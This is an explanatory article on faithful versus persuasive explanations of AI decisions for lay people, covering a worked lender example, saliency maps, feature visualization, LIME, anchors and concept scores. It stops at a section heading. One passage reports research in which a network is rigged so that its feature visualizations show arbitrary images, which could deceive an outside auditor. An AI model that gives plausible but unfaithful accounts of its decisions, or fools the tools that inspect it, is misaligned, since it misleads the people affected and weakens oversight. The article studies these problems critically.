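# Faithful and persuasive explanations of AI decisions for lay audiences

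## What makes an explanation faithful, and what makes it persuasive?

An explanation of an AI decision is a reason given to a person for what an AI system did. A patient may see a scan with a red patch over the suspect region, and a borrower may get a letter listing the grounds for a refusal. A chatbot user may see some reasoning above the answer, usually in edited form. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) note in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what appear to be summaries of the text their models write before answering. Most of these readers are a lay audience, meaning people with no training in machine learning and usually none in the field of the decision, such as medicine or credit.

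The *model* is the part of the system that makes the decision. It turns an *input* (the scan, the application form, the question) into an output through a chain of calculations. In a large neural network, nobody can follow that chain by reading the numbers, so the reason for a decision usually comes from somewhere else. Researchers call an explanation *post-hoc* when a separate step produces it for a finished model or decision. That step often doesn't need access to the inside of the model. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report from the US standards agency NIST, describes how the explaining software can try chosen inputs on the model and record the outputs. Because a post-hoc explanation is put together afterwards, it can give the wrong reason for the decision.

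*Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation reports what produced the model's decision. *Plausibility* is how convincing a person finds the explanation as an account of that decision. *Persuasiveness* is how far it moves the person to accept the decision. Researchers use these terms loosely. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives persuasiveness as another name for plausibility. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) warns that some researchers use "faithful" for a different property, whether an output sticks to what the user supplied. A summary can match its source document even if nobody knows how the model produced it.

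### A lender with two factors and one reason

Suppose a lender gives each applicant 1 to 4 points for their income band, and 4 more if they live in a postcode the lender favours. It approves anyone with 5 points or more.

The postcode alone determines the outcome in all eight possible cases, although the formula seems to weigh two things. Scores outside the favoured postcodes run from 1 to 4 and all fall short, while scores inside them run from 5 to 8 and all pass.

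An applicant in band 2 who lives outside the favoured area scores 2, and the lender refuses her. If the letter reads "your income is too low", she will probably believe it, because people know that lenders care about income. But that reason is false. In band 4 she would score 4 and still be refused, while with her current income and a postcode inside the favoured area she would score 6. The faithful reason is "your postcode", though she would not welcome it. If she relied on the letter, she could spend years raising her income and be refused again.

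The letter is meant to explain the refusal, but she would have been refused whatever her income band. Income did supply both of her points, so "Income gave you 2 points" is a faithful statement about her score, but it doesn't explain why she was refused.

| | Persuasive | Unpersuasive |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful** | "You live in a postcode we favour", to an applicant who got the loan | "You live outside the postcodes we favour", to an applicant who did not |
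| **Unfaithful** | "Your income is too low" | "You applied on a Tuesday" |

The rows of this table follow from arithmetic, but the columns are guesses about borrowers that only an experiment with borrowers could confirm. The table also shows why it is useful to distinguish plausibility from persuasiveness. A refused applicant may fight the decision precisely because she finds the postcode reason entirely believable.

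Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, imagine two cases in which a faithful explanation differs from a plausible one. In the first, a language model predicts a patient's risk of epilepsy and cites white blood cell count and serotonin levels, so the physician accepts the prediction. But the model actually relied on the number of days since the last visit, or on the weekday of the appointment. In the second, a student asks for the value of 5! (five factorial). A faithful explanation might be that the model had memorised the answer, but the student needs to see 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the right balance between faithfulness and plausibility depends on the use, though researchers disagree about whether designers should pursue plausibility at all.

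### Four things that "a good explanation" can mean

A borrower who wonders whether she got a good explanation could be asking whether the decision was correct, whether the explanation is faithful, whether she can understand it, or whether it persuades her. People often confuse these questions. Phillips and colleagues give separate names to correctness ("decision accuracy"), faithfulness ("explanation accuracy") and understandability ("meaningful").

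An explanation is faithful if it gives the model's actual reason for a decision, whether or not the decision was correct. The model refused the applicant in band 2 because of her postcode, so an explanation that cites her postcode is faithful even if she would have repaid every instalment and the refusal was a mistake. "Your income is too low" would be unfaithful even if she would have defaulted and the refusal was right.

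A faithful explanation of a wrong decision can be the most useful kind. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately built a bad image classifier. They trained it to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so it learned to detect snow. They then showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, including a husky in snow that it had labelled a wolf. Ten students trusted the classifier at first, but only three did after seeing explanations that highlighted the background. The number who named snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. The faithful explanations made the model less persuasive, which was the right result. But the students had all taken a graduate course in machine learning, so they knew what a misleading cue was and why it mattered. A lay audience may not have drawn the same conclusion.

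An explanation can be faithful or persuasive without being understood. "2 + 0 < 5" is a faithful explanation of the refusal, but it would baffle nearly everyone who received it. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plausible to Actionable* that technical vocabulary in a medical explanation may convince a non-expert even when a doctor would spot flawed reasoning or invented content.

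### Where the distinction came from

Before the current vocabulary came into use, Lipton (2016) warned in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that people who tune explanations to satisfy subjective demands may end up, deliberately or not, with "misleading but plausible explanations". Lipton compared this to employers and admissions officers who justify their choices by citing "leadership" or "originality", reasons that often disguise racial or gender discrimination.

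Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, calls strategies for these two aims *descriptive* and *persuasive*. A descriptive strategy produces the explanation that matches the model as closely as the chosen format allows. A persuasive strategy gives up some of that match to suit the reader's preferences, knowledge or patience. Herman uses "persuasive" broadly enough to include cutting a decision tree (a flowchart of questions) from 40 levels to 10 so that a person can read it.

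In a position paper without experiments, Herman criticized researchers for grading explanations by showing them to people and measuring trust or comprehension. People trust models that match their expectations, so when a user has a faulty picture of the model, an explanation can score higher by agreeing with that picture. If the lender's letters were tested on borrowers who assume that income decides, the false letter could well score higher. Publication would then compound the error, because researchers copy the methods that score highest. Herman proposed that researchers first build a fully descriptive explanation and then adapt it to the reader in a separate step, so that they control how much accuracy they give up.

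Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, took up Herman's distinction and supplied the definitions that later papers cite. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to humans, and faithfulness is "how accurately it reflects the true reasoning process of the model". They complained that many authors conflated the two or didn't say which one they were measuring. For example, a text generator that learns to explain a model's decisions by imitating explanations people wrote will sound convincing, but nothing in its training makes its explanations reflect the model's reasoning.

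To illustrate the danger, they describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge believes reflects the model's reasoning. They write that a plausible but unfaithful explanation "may be the worst-case scenario", presumably because it gives the judge no reason to look further. An absurd explanation would put the judge on guard, and with no explanation the judge would at least know that the reason is unknown.

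They also argued that human judgement should have no place in measuring faithfulness, since anyone who could recognise a faithful explanation by looking would already understand the model and not need the explanation. Better decisions by users are also weak evidence of faithfulness. In their example, a system highlights random meaningful words when its answer is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust answers with sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlights would tell them nothing about how the model reached its answers.

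### Faithful to what, and how far?

Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness comes in degrees. An explanation is simpler than the model it explains, so it leaves something out, and researchers who look for an input on which it is wrong will find one. Jacovi and Goldberg call strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and would rather ask for which models, tasks and inputs an explanation is faithful *enough*. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), a paper on a recent technique for turning a network's internal numbers into sentences, still adopts this graded view.

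The lender example shows that faithfulness can be a matter of degree. If the lender adds a fifth income band, worth 5 points, there are ten possible cases, and "the postcode decides" is right about nine of them. It fails only for top earners outside the favoured area, who get their loans anyway. The rule still describes the lender well overall, but it is a bad explanation to give one of those top earners. "Your income is too low" is also no longer plainly false, because a refused applicant could now win approval either by moving house or by reaching the fifth band.

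Degrees of *what*, though? Jacovi and Goldberg found no agreed formal definition, only three assumptions underneath the tests that researchers were already using:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way.
- On similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar.
- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each contributes independently.

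The assumption about two models is stronger than it looks. With the original four bands, a rival lender could ignore income, approve everyone in the favoured postcodes, and make the same eight decisions by a different calculation. Whether the two lenders owe their customers the same explanation depends on whether a faithful explanation must describe the steps of the calculation or what the outcome depended on. Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that any of the three assumptions holds for language models, which can answer the same question differently from one run to the next, change an answer when someone deletes a comma, and keep answering from stored knowledge after a tester has removed the relevant words.

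*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes a working definition that avoids some of this: an explanation is faithful if people who have seen it get better at predicting what the model does with similar inputs. Someone told "the postcode" can predict how the lender will treat every other applicant, while someone told "low income" will wrongly expect a band 4 neighbour to get the loan. By this standard the two lenders should give the same explanation, which seems right for a borrower, but perhaps not for an auditor who wants to know what data the lender collects. The measure is still indirect. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that nobody can observe a language model's decision process directly, so every test relies on a proxy, results can vary across tasks and models, and validation is still an open problem.

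A reader can also misread a faithful explanation. In a follow-up paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) redefined faithfulness as an accurate description of the causes of a decision and showed why that is not sufficient. They examined systems in which one component selects words from a text and another decides on the basis of those words alone. The highlighted words are provably everything the deciding component received, so a reader assumes that their meaning mattered. But the selecting component could have already determined the answer and encoded it in the *position* of the highlights. To see whether this was possible, Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate program to predict the decision from the positions alone. On one two-way sentiment task, where chance is 50%, it was correct 59.7% and 62.8% of the time for two systems,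 and 52.2% for a third. The positions therefore carried some information about the answer, but the experiment cannot show whether the deciding components used it.

### Why lay people are a special case

People can check an explanation against the model or against knowledge of the field. A radiologist can at least judge whether the region an explanation highlights on a chest X-ray makes medical sense, but the patient can rarely do either check.

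Knowledge of the field does not always help people judge faithfulness, because a radiologist can find a reason medically sensible whether or not the model used it. Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, asked 22 computer science students and 22 doctors to recommend or reject image classifiers for butterflies and chest X-rays. Some explanations were faithful and others were not, and each kind highlighted a sensible region of the image in some cases and an irrelevant one in others. Participants who knew the subject judged by whether the region was sensible. Those who did not tended to judge by faithfulness, although not all of this group's results were statistically significant.

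This result is less encouraging for lay people than it sounds, because the researchers gave participants a faithfulness score for each explanation, either very low (such as 0.05) or very high (such as 0.95), and had taught them how to read it. The models were imaginary, and the researchers had drawn the highlights by hand. So the study shows that people without subject knowledge will use a faithfulness score if they get one, but refusal letters don't include one.

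Publishing the model itself would be of limited help to non-experts. Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues (2022), in *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine*, observe that even models practitioners find easy to read, such as a weighted sum of a few factors, can be nearly opaque to them. The lender's formula fits on one line, but a borrower who read it would see income listed first and would have to work through the cases to discover that income never changes the outcome.

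## How are a model's decisions turned into pictures?

To an image classifier, a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels is about 150,000 numbers. The classifier puts these through many layers of arithmetic to produce a score for each class, such as "husky" or "wolf". This calculation is too long to publish as a one-line formula, so the score is usually explained with an *attribution*, which gives each part of the input a number for how much it contributed to the score. Software turns the attribution numbers into colours and lays them over the photograph to make a *heat map*, also called a saliency map.

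Dozens of methods can compute the numbers, and their results often disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks. The median correlation between two methods' rankings of the inputs for the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Much of the disagreement arises because each method measures something slightly different, depending on choices that users rarely see.

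### Maps from gradients

The simplest heat map shows how much the class score would change if a given pixel became very slightly brighter. This quantity is called the *gradient*. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman presented an early version of this map in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013). One calculation, running backward through the network from the score to the pixels, gives the gradient for every pixel.

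Because the gradient describes only tiny changes, it can miss what produced the score. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives an example with a single input, x. The output equals x until x reaches 1, and then it stays at 1. If x goes from 0 to 2, the output rises from 0 to 1, entirely because of x. But at x = 2 the output is flat, so the gradient is 0 and the map is blank. Something similar happens in a real network when an image contains more than enough evidence for a class, since a small change to any pixel barely changes the score.

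*Gradient times input* multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's own value. For a model that only adds up weighted inputs, this gives each input's exact contribution. In the example it gives 2 × 0 = 0, so the map is still blank. It also gives zero to every pixel whose value is 0, and these are often the black pixels.

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed *Integrated Gradients* to deal with the flat stretch. The method starts from an image made of replacement values, usually all black (papers call this image the baseline), and fades the photograph in gradually. It averages each pixel's gradient along the way and multiplies the average by the pixel's total change:

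IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here F is the class score, x is the photograph, x′ is the starting image, i picks out one pixel value, and α runs from 0 (all black) to 1 (the full photograph). In practice, a computer approximates the integral in 20 to 300 steps. In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the route from 0 to 2 and 0 for the second half, so it averages ½. Multiplying by the total change of 2 gives 1, which is how much the output rose. The attributions always add up to the difference between the photograph's score and the starting image's score, a property called *completeness*.

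Completeness fixes the total credit but not how it is divided among the inputs. Suppose a function outputs the smaller of two inputs, and the inputs are 1 and 3. Starting from zero, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the input with the value 1. A rival method averages over the orders in which the inputs could be introduced, and gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer is "somewhat subjective", but they also argue that their method is the only one of its kind to meet certain mathematical conditions. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report that later papers gave counterexamples to the uniqueness claims, and they supply four new sets of conditions that do single out the method.

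The starting image matters at least as much. If it is black, a perfectly black pixel gets no credit because xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero, even if the model recognised a black cat by its fur.

The same thing happens with the lender who refused an applicant over her postcode. She scored 2 points, all from income. If the starting point is an empty form with no points, Integrated Gradients gives 2 to income and 0 to postcode. A heat map would highlight the income box, which is the same false reason as in the letter. If the starting point is an applicant with her income and a favoured postcode, who scores 6, the method gives 0 to income and −4 to postcode. Both maps are correct accounts of her score, but only the second compares her with somebody who got the loan.

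### Guided Backpropagation

Gradient maps of photographs tend to look like scattered specks. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, got much cleaner pictures by changing how the gradient signal is passed backward through the network. Many image networks contain a step called ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. An ordinary gradient calculation drops the backward signal wherever ReLU produced a zero on the way forward. Their method, *Guided Backpropagation*, also drops every negative backward signal. These signals come from parts of the network that lowered the class's score, so the method discards evidence against the class. Springenberg and colleagues note that the result is no longer a true gradient.

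The pictures are crisp, but they reveal little about the decision. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, applied the method to a photograph of a cat and a dog, and the map for "cat" looked almost the same as the map for "dog". Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, found that an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using any model, produces very similar pictures. They also found that the maps barely changed when they replaced the model's learned numbers with random ones. A lay viewer could easily take a neat outline of a dog as evidence that the model recognised the dog, when it mostly shows that the photograph contains a dog-shaped edge.

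### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju and colleagues designed their own method, Grad-CAM, to give different maps for different classes. It uses a layer near the end of the network whose output is a stack of small grids called *feature maps*. Each feature map has high values where the layer has detected some pattern, such as fur or the edge of an ear. The method then takes four steps:

1. For each feature map, compute the gradient of the class score with respect to every cell, and average these gradients. The average is the map's weight.
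2. Multiply each feature map by its weight and add the results together, cell by cell.
3. Set every negative total to zero.
4. Enlarge the grid to the size of the photograph.

Here are the second and third steps for two feature maps of 2 by 2 cells:

| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map one (weight 0.5) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Map two (weight −0.2) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
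| Weighted sum | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.4 |
| After setting negatives to zero | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The viewer sees one warm patch at the top left. The picture leaves out the pattern at the bottom right, which counted against the class almost as strongly as the patch counted for it. If the class is "wolf" and that pattern is a dog collar, the viewer will not learn that the collar lowered the score or that the decision was close.

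Selvaraju and colleagues included the third step because they wanted to show only what raises the score, and they expected negative areas to belong to other classes. Without this step, the maps sometimes highlighted more than the object and were worse at locating it. But a map can locate the object without showing the model's evidence. For the classifier that detected wolves by the snow around them, a faithful map should highlight the snow rather than the wolf.

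Averaging the gradients also loses information. Suppose raising a feature map's top left cell would raise the score, and raising its bottom right cell would lower the score by the same amount. The average is zero, so Grad-CAM gives the feature map no weight, even if its top left cell contributed a lot to the decision. Sarpong and Commey describe a variant called HiResCAM that skips the averaging and applies each cell's own gradient. It is more faithful, but its maps are less smooth.

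The final picture is also coarser than it looks. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the grid was 14 by 14, so each cell covers a block 16 pixels wide on a photograph 224 pixels wide. The soft edges of the coloured patch come from the enlargement. Such a map can show that the cat mattered, but not whether its stripes led to the label "tiger cat". To recover that detail, Selvaraju and colleagues multiplied the map by one from Guided Backpropagation, but the combination failed the same randomization test that Guided Backpropagation had failed.

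### Maps from hiding parts of the image

Another approach is to change the photograph and see what happens to the score. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) applied one such method, *occlusion*, to image networks. A program slides a patch across the photograph and records how far the score falls at each position. If the "dog" score drops from 0.9 to 0.3 when the patch covers the head, the program records 0.6 for the head. The method needs no access to the inside of the model, but it has to run the model once for every position of the patch.

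Occlusion can miss evidence that appears twice in a photograph. Suppose a classifier gives "face" a score of 1 if at least one eye is visible and 0 otherwise. Covering either eye alone doesn't change the score, so both eyes get an importance of 0 and the map is blank, even though the score depends only on the eyes.

RISE avoids this by hiding many random combinations of regions. In effect, each region's value is the average score of the masked images in which that region stayed visible. If each region has an even chance of being hidden, each eye gets a value of 1, because the score is always 1 when that eye is visible. A cheek gets 0.75, because at least one eye is visible in three quarters of the images that show the cheek. The eyes now stand out, but the cheek also has a high value even though it doesn't affect the score. RISE values are therefore informative only relative to one another.

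Both methods also depend on what fills the hidden part. A photograph with a grey square in it is unlike anything in the training data, so the score may fall because the image is strange rather than because the hidden part was important. Programs can use black, a blur or a computer-generated filling instead, and the choice can change the map.

### Similar images

Instead of colouring the photograph, some systems show similar images whose labels are already known. For example, a system that classifies a mole as benign might show three benign moles that resemble it. To find similar images, these systems commonly compare *activations*, the lists of numbers that a network computes at its intermediate layers. The system stores the activations for a collection of labelled images, computes them for the new image, and retrieves the images whose activations are closest.

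Lay people can read such a display without training, but it doesn't show why the network treats the images as similar. The reason may be the moles' shape, their colour or the lighting in the clinic, and the viewer will probably assume it is medical. The display also doesn't establish that those images influenced the decision. Designers can combine examples with heat maps, and *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (2021) tested such combinations, with helpful examples in some conditions and random ones in others.

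### Feature visualization

*Feature visualization* creates an image that shows what one part of a network responds to. A program picks a *unit*, one of the network's small calculating elements, and starts from random noise. It then repeatedly changes the pixels to raise the unit's activation. The raw results look noisy, so researchers add rules that favour natural-looking images. The finished picture might be a swirl of dog snouts or feathers. It describes the unit in general and does not explain any single decision.

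These pictures became popular because they seemed to isolate what a unit detects. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested whether they help people predict what activates a unit. Participants saw reference images for a unit and then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. With synthetic references they were right 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With ordinary photographs that strongly activated the unit, included only as a simple comparison, they were right 92% of the time and answered almost four seconds faster. This experiment had only ten participants, but a second one with 23 also found the photographs more helpful, and it found no significant difference between experts and lay participants. The researchers deliberately made the task easy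 by choosing photographs with extreme activations.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, set a harder task. They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a square covering a different place. Participants had to pick the copy that activated the unit more. To avoid technical vocabulary, the instructions described images as more or less "favoured" by a machine. People who saw no reference images were right 60% of the time, presumably because they guessed that the main object mattered. Synthetic images raised this to 67%, but natural photographs and two other kinds of reference image did about as well, so the synthetic images lacked the special advantage their supporters had expected.

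Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, asked whether the pictures are accurate. They showed that somebody with access to a network can make its pictures display anything. They added a small circuit that detects whether the input is a natural photograph or a synthetic image being generated for a visualization. One altered unit responded to feathers in photographs, but its visualization showed a doughnut. By repeating the circuit for every unit in the network's final layer, they could swap all of that layer's visualizations around or replace them with arbitrary images such as the Mona Lisa, while accuracy on ordinary photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. A company could in principle use this to deceive an outside auditor.

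Geirhos and colleagues also tested an unaltered network, which matters more for everyday use. If a synthetic "cat" image shows how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units as photographs of real cats do. In the first two thirds of the network's layers, its activations resembled those for real cats about as little as the activations for photographs of unrelated things did. The similarity rose only in the last third. The test covered one network and one visualization method, but they also proved a general limit. A feature visualization shows where a unit's response is highest, which reveals very little about its response to other images. Without strong extra knowledge about the unit, nobody can guarantee a correct prediction of even whether its response to a new photograph will be closer to its maximum or its minimum. They recommend using the pictures to form ideas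 about a network, not to confirm them.

More recent work combines several kinds of picture. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, first found a flaw in Borowski and colleagues' two-choice test. Participants also see images that activate the unit very weakly, so they can rule out the wrong answer without understanding the unit. When Colin and colleagues replaced the strongly activating images with nearly uninformative ones, participants were still right 60.0% of the time for one model and 53.6% for another. Participants in the first experiment may therefore have reached some of their 82% and 92% accuracy by elimination. Natural photographs still did better when Borowski and colleagues showed only a single strongly activating image (73% against 65%), so the photographs' lead does not depend on this flaw.

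Colin and colleagues then analysed answers from 377 people recruited online. Each person saw a synthetic image, nine natural photographs and the matching RISE maps for one feature of a model. Some had to click where the feature would appear in a new photograph, and others had to describe it in words. A model trained in the older way, on labelled images, scored 86 on the clicking task, where 50 is chance, while four newer general-purpose models scored between 71 and 80. DINOv2, one of the newer models, had the lowest clicking score and the least agreement between people's descriptions, but people felt most confident when describing its features. The differences in confidence were small (3.38 to 3.68 out of 5), but they somewhat support the warning that models "can feel more interpretable than they are". Because everyone saw all three kinds of picture together, the study can't show how much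 the synthetic images contributed.

### One set of numbers, many pictures

After a method has produced its numbers, somebody has to decide how to draw them, and the same model can give different pictures depending on that choice. In the Grad-CAM example, the weighted sum was 0.5 at the top left and −0.4 at the bottom right. Grad-CAM drops the negative number, so the viewer sees one patch. A program that takes *absolute values*, ignoring minus signs, would draw two patches of nearly equal brightness, and the viewer would probably conclude that both supported the class. A program that draws positive numbers in red and negative ones in blue would show that the top left supported the class and the bottom right counted against it.

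Showing only absolute values can hide a broken explanation. When Adebayo and colleagues scrambled a network's upper layers, the absolute-value maps from Integrated Gradients still showed the outline of a bird, although the pattern of plus and minus signs was unrelated to the original.

*Smoothing* makes speckled maps easier to look at. A method called SmoothGrad adds random noise to many copies of the photograph, computes a map for each copy and averages the maps. Whoever makes the picture chooses how much noise to add. Sarpong and Commey point out that the average gradient is an exact gradient of a smoothed version of the model, not of the model that made the decision. If the program takes absolute values before averaging, the result isn't the gradient of any smoothed model.

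Most programs also *rescale* the numbers so that the smallest gets the coldest colour and the largest gets the hottest. In the RISE example, this would turn the eyes, at 1, red and the cheek, at 0.75, blue. Rescaling can be useful there, but it also gives every map a red spot, whether the model relied on that spot heavily or hardly at all.

Drawing a single overlay in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (2022) involves several such decisions. The code rescales the attribution map and separates the pixels above 75% of the maximum from the rest. It blurs the high group, rescales both groups again and gives the high group four times the weight of the low one. It then applies the *jet* colour scale, which runs from blue through green to red, and blends the result half and half with the photograph. If we ignore the blur, two pixels at 74% and 76% of the maximum end up at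 about 0.2 and 0.6 on the colour scale, which are roughly blue and yellowish green. A viewer would see a clear boundary where the attribution method found almost no difference.

Jet overlays are among the most common ways to show a heat map, but their colours can clash with the photograph's, and unimportant regions stay visible and can draw the eye. *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* therefore compared jet overlays with a version that uses the same numbers to blur the unimportant regions.

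Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, measured how much the drawing style affects people's judgements. They showed Grad-CAM maps to 90 people, most of whom had no background in AI. A third saw the maps as plain masks that mark regions as in or out, a third as contour lines, and a third as heat maps. For each photograph, participants picked which of nine versions, made with different settings, captured the object well. The style made no significant difference by itself. But as the maps fitted the object better, approval rose nearly twice as fast for heat maps and contours as for masks, apparently because people could discount the fainter areas.

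Participants also approved maps that were too large more often than maps that were too small. They approved an average of 3.6 of the nine versions when the map spilled over the object's edges, and 2.4 when it covered only part of the object. Zhao and colleagues had asked whether the map matched the object, not whether it showed what the model had used, so participants were judging plausibility. A designer can therefore get more approval by drawing a large patch over the whole animal, even if the model based its decision on one ear.

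## How are they turned into rules, concepts and sounds?

Heat maps colour the pixels of an image, but a loan application has no pixels, and a voice recording has none that a listener would recognise. To explain decisions about such inputs, software can write a short rule, name a concept such as "stripes", or play back part of a sound. Most people find a sentence or a sound easier to understand than a heat map, but it can be just as unfaithful.

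### Rules fitted to a model

A *surrogate* is a simple model, such as a short list of rules, that a program fits to imitate a complex one. The program runs the complex model on many inputs, records its decisions, and looks for a simple model that makes the same decisions. To build a decision tree, for example, it tries yes-or-no questions about the inputs ("Is the income above band 2?") and keeps the one that best separates approvals from refusals. It repeats the search within each group until the tree reaches a size limit. A *rule list* puts the rules in order ("if A, refuse; otherwise, if B, approve; otherwise, refuse"), and the reader stops at the first one that applies. Some models are readable rules from the start and need no surrogate.

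A surrogate's *fidelity* is its rate of agreement with the model. If the two give the same decision for 90 of 100 applicants, the fidelity is 90%. This is not the same as faithfulness, as the lender from the earlier example shows, whose decisions depend only on the postcode. Suppose that better-paid people mostly live in the favoured postcodes:

| | Income band 1 or 2 | Income band 3 or 4 |
|---|---|---|
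| **Favoured postcode** | 5 applicants, all approved | 45 applicants, all approved |
| **Other postcode** | 45 applicants, all refused | 5 applicants, all refused |

The rule "approve bands 3 and 4, refuse bands 1 and 2" matches the lender on 90 of these 100 applicants. But it gives the wrong reason, because a refused applicant who moved up from band 2 to band 4 would be refused again. The rule works only because income tracks postcode among these applicants. In a city where income did not vary by postcode, half of the approved applicants and half of the refused ones would fall in bands 3 and 4, and the agreement would drop to 50%.

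A program given both incomes and postcodes would find the postcode rule, which matches all 100 decisions. If the postcodes were left out, by oversight or because the lender wanted to hide them, the program would produce the income rule instead. Fidelity can also be high simply because most of the decisions are the same. If a model approves 90 of 100 applicants, the rule "approve everyone" has a fidelity of 90% but doesn't explain why the model approved or rejected anyone.

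### LIME

*LIME* (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) imitates the model only in the neighbourhood of one input. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin used it to highlight the snow in their husky experiment. It works in four steps:

1. Divide the input into parts that people recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of a photograph.
2. Make many altered copies, each with a different selection of parts removed.
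3. Run the model on every copy and record the score.
4. Fit a weighted sum to the scores, and report each part's weight as its importance.

The weighted sum is g(z) = w₀ + w₁z₁ + … + w_d z_d, where zᵢ is 1 if part i is present and 0 if it is missing. The program chooses the weights that minimise Σ π(z)(f(z) − g(z))², where f(z) is the model's score for a copy and π(z) gives more influence to copies that resemble the original.

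Suppose a photograph has two parts, the animal and the snow. The "wolf" score is 0.9 for the whole photograph, 0.8 without the animal, 0.2 without the snow and 0.1 without either. LIME gives the snow a weight of 0.7 and the animal a weight of 0.1, with a base of 0.1. Adding the base to the weights of the parts that are present gives all four scores.

In most models, the contributions of the parts don't simply add up. The earlier "face" classifier, for example, needs only one visible eye to give a score of 1. If all four combinations of visible and covered eyes count equally, LIME gives each eye a weight of 0.5 and sets the base at 0.25. This improves on occlusion, which gave both eyes zero. But with one eye covered, LIME's sum is 0.75, while the classifier's score is still 1. Someone who saw the two weights would wrongly expect covering one eye to lower the score.

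Because LIME usually picks its copies at random, a second run can produce different weights. *Towards Musically Meaningful Explanations Using Source Separation* (Haunschmid, Manilow and Widmer, 2020) describes this instability as one of the method's main problems. An earlier application of LIME to music divided each recording into about 300 parts and needed 50,000 copies for one explanation.

### Anchors and counterfactual statements

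An *anchor* is a rule whose conditions, when met, almost always lead the model to the same decision, whatever the rest of the input. The program starts with no conditions and adds facts about the input one at a time. It tests each rule by varying everything else, and stops when the decision stays the same in, for example, 95% of the variations. For the refused applicant, the rule "you live outside the favoured postcodes" passes because the decision stays the same in 100% of them.

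The result depends on how the program varies everything else. If it draws whole applicants from the table above, the lender refuses 45 of the 50 people in bands 1 and 2. The rule "Your income is in band 1 or 2" then holds 90% of the time and would pass a 90% threshold. If the program instead keeps the income fixed and tosses a coin to choose between a favoured postcode and another one, the rule holds half the time and fails.

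A *counterfactual statement* names a change that would have reversed the decision, such as "with one fewer late payment you would have been approved". The program looks for the smallest such change. In *Towards Relatable Explainable AI with the Perceptual Process*, Zhang and Lim (2022) argue that people who ask why they didn't get the expected result want to know which facts would have had to differ. A list of how much each fact weighed doesn't answer that. The program can also check the statement by running the model on the changed application, so it doesn't have to rely on an imitation of the model.

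A counterfactual statement can be true and still leave out most of the reasons for a decision. In the earlier example with the fifth income band, an applicant in band 4 outside the favoured postcodes could get the loan by moving up one band or by moving to a favoured postcode. Which change is "smallest" depends on how the designer measures distance between applications. If moving up one band counts as a smaller change than moving house, her letter will mention only income, and she won't learn that her present income would have been enough at another address. Some counterfactual statements also describe changes that nobody can make, such as undoing a late payment.

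### Concept scores

*TCAV*, short for Testing with Concept Activation Vectors, measures whether a user-chosen concept affects a model's score for a class. To find out whether stripes matter to the class "zebra", the user collects a set of striped pictures and a set of random ones. The program records the network's activations for both sets at one layer and finds the direction that best separates them. It then calculates whether a tiny step in that direction would raise the zebra score for each photograph in a set of zebra photographs. If it would for 80 of 100 photographs, the TCAV score is 0.8. Random pictures produce some score too, so researchers repeat the procedure with several random sets and discount any concept that scores no better than random pictures.

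The score only counts the photographs that showed a rise, however small, but a lay reader could easily take 0.8 to mean that stripes account for 80% of the decision. The score describes the class in general, so it doesn't explain why the network called a particular animal a zebra. The method also tests only the concepts that somebody supplies, so a user who never thought of snow would not have used it to discover that the husky classifier relied on snow.

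### Why heat maps work badly for sound

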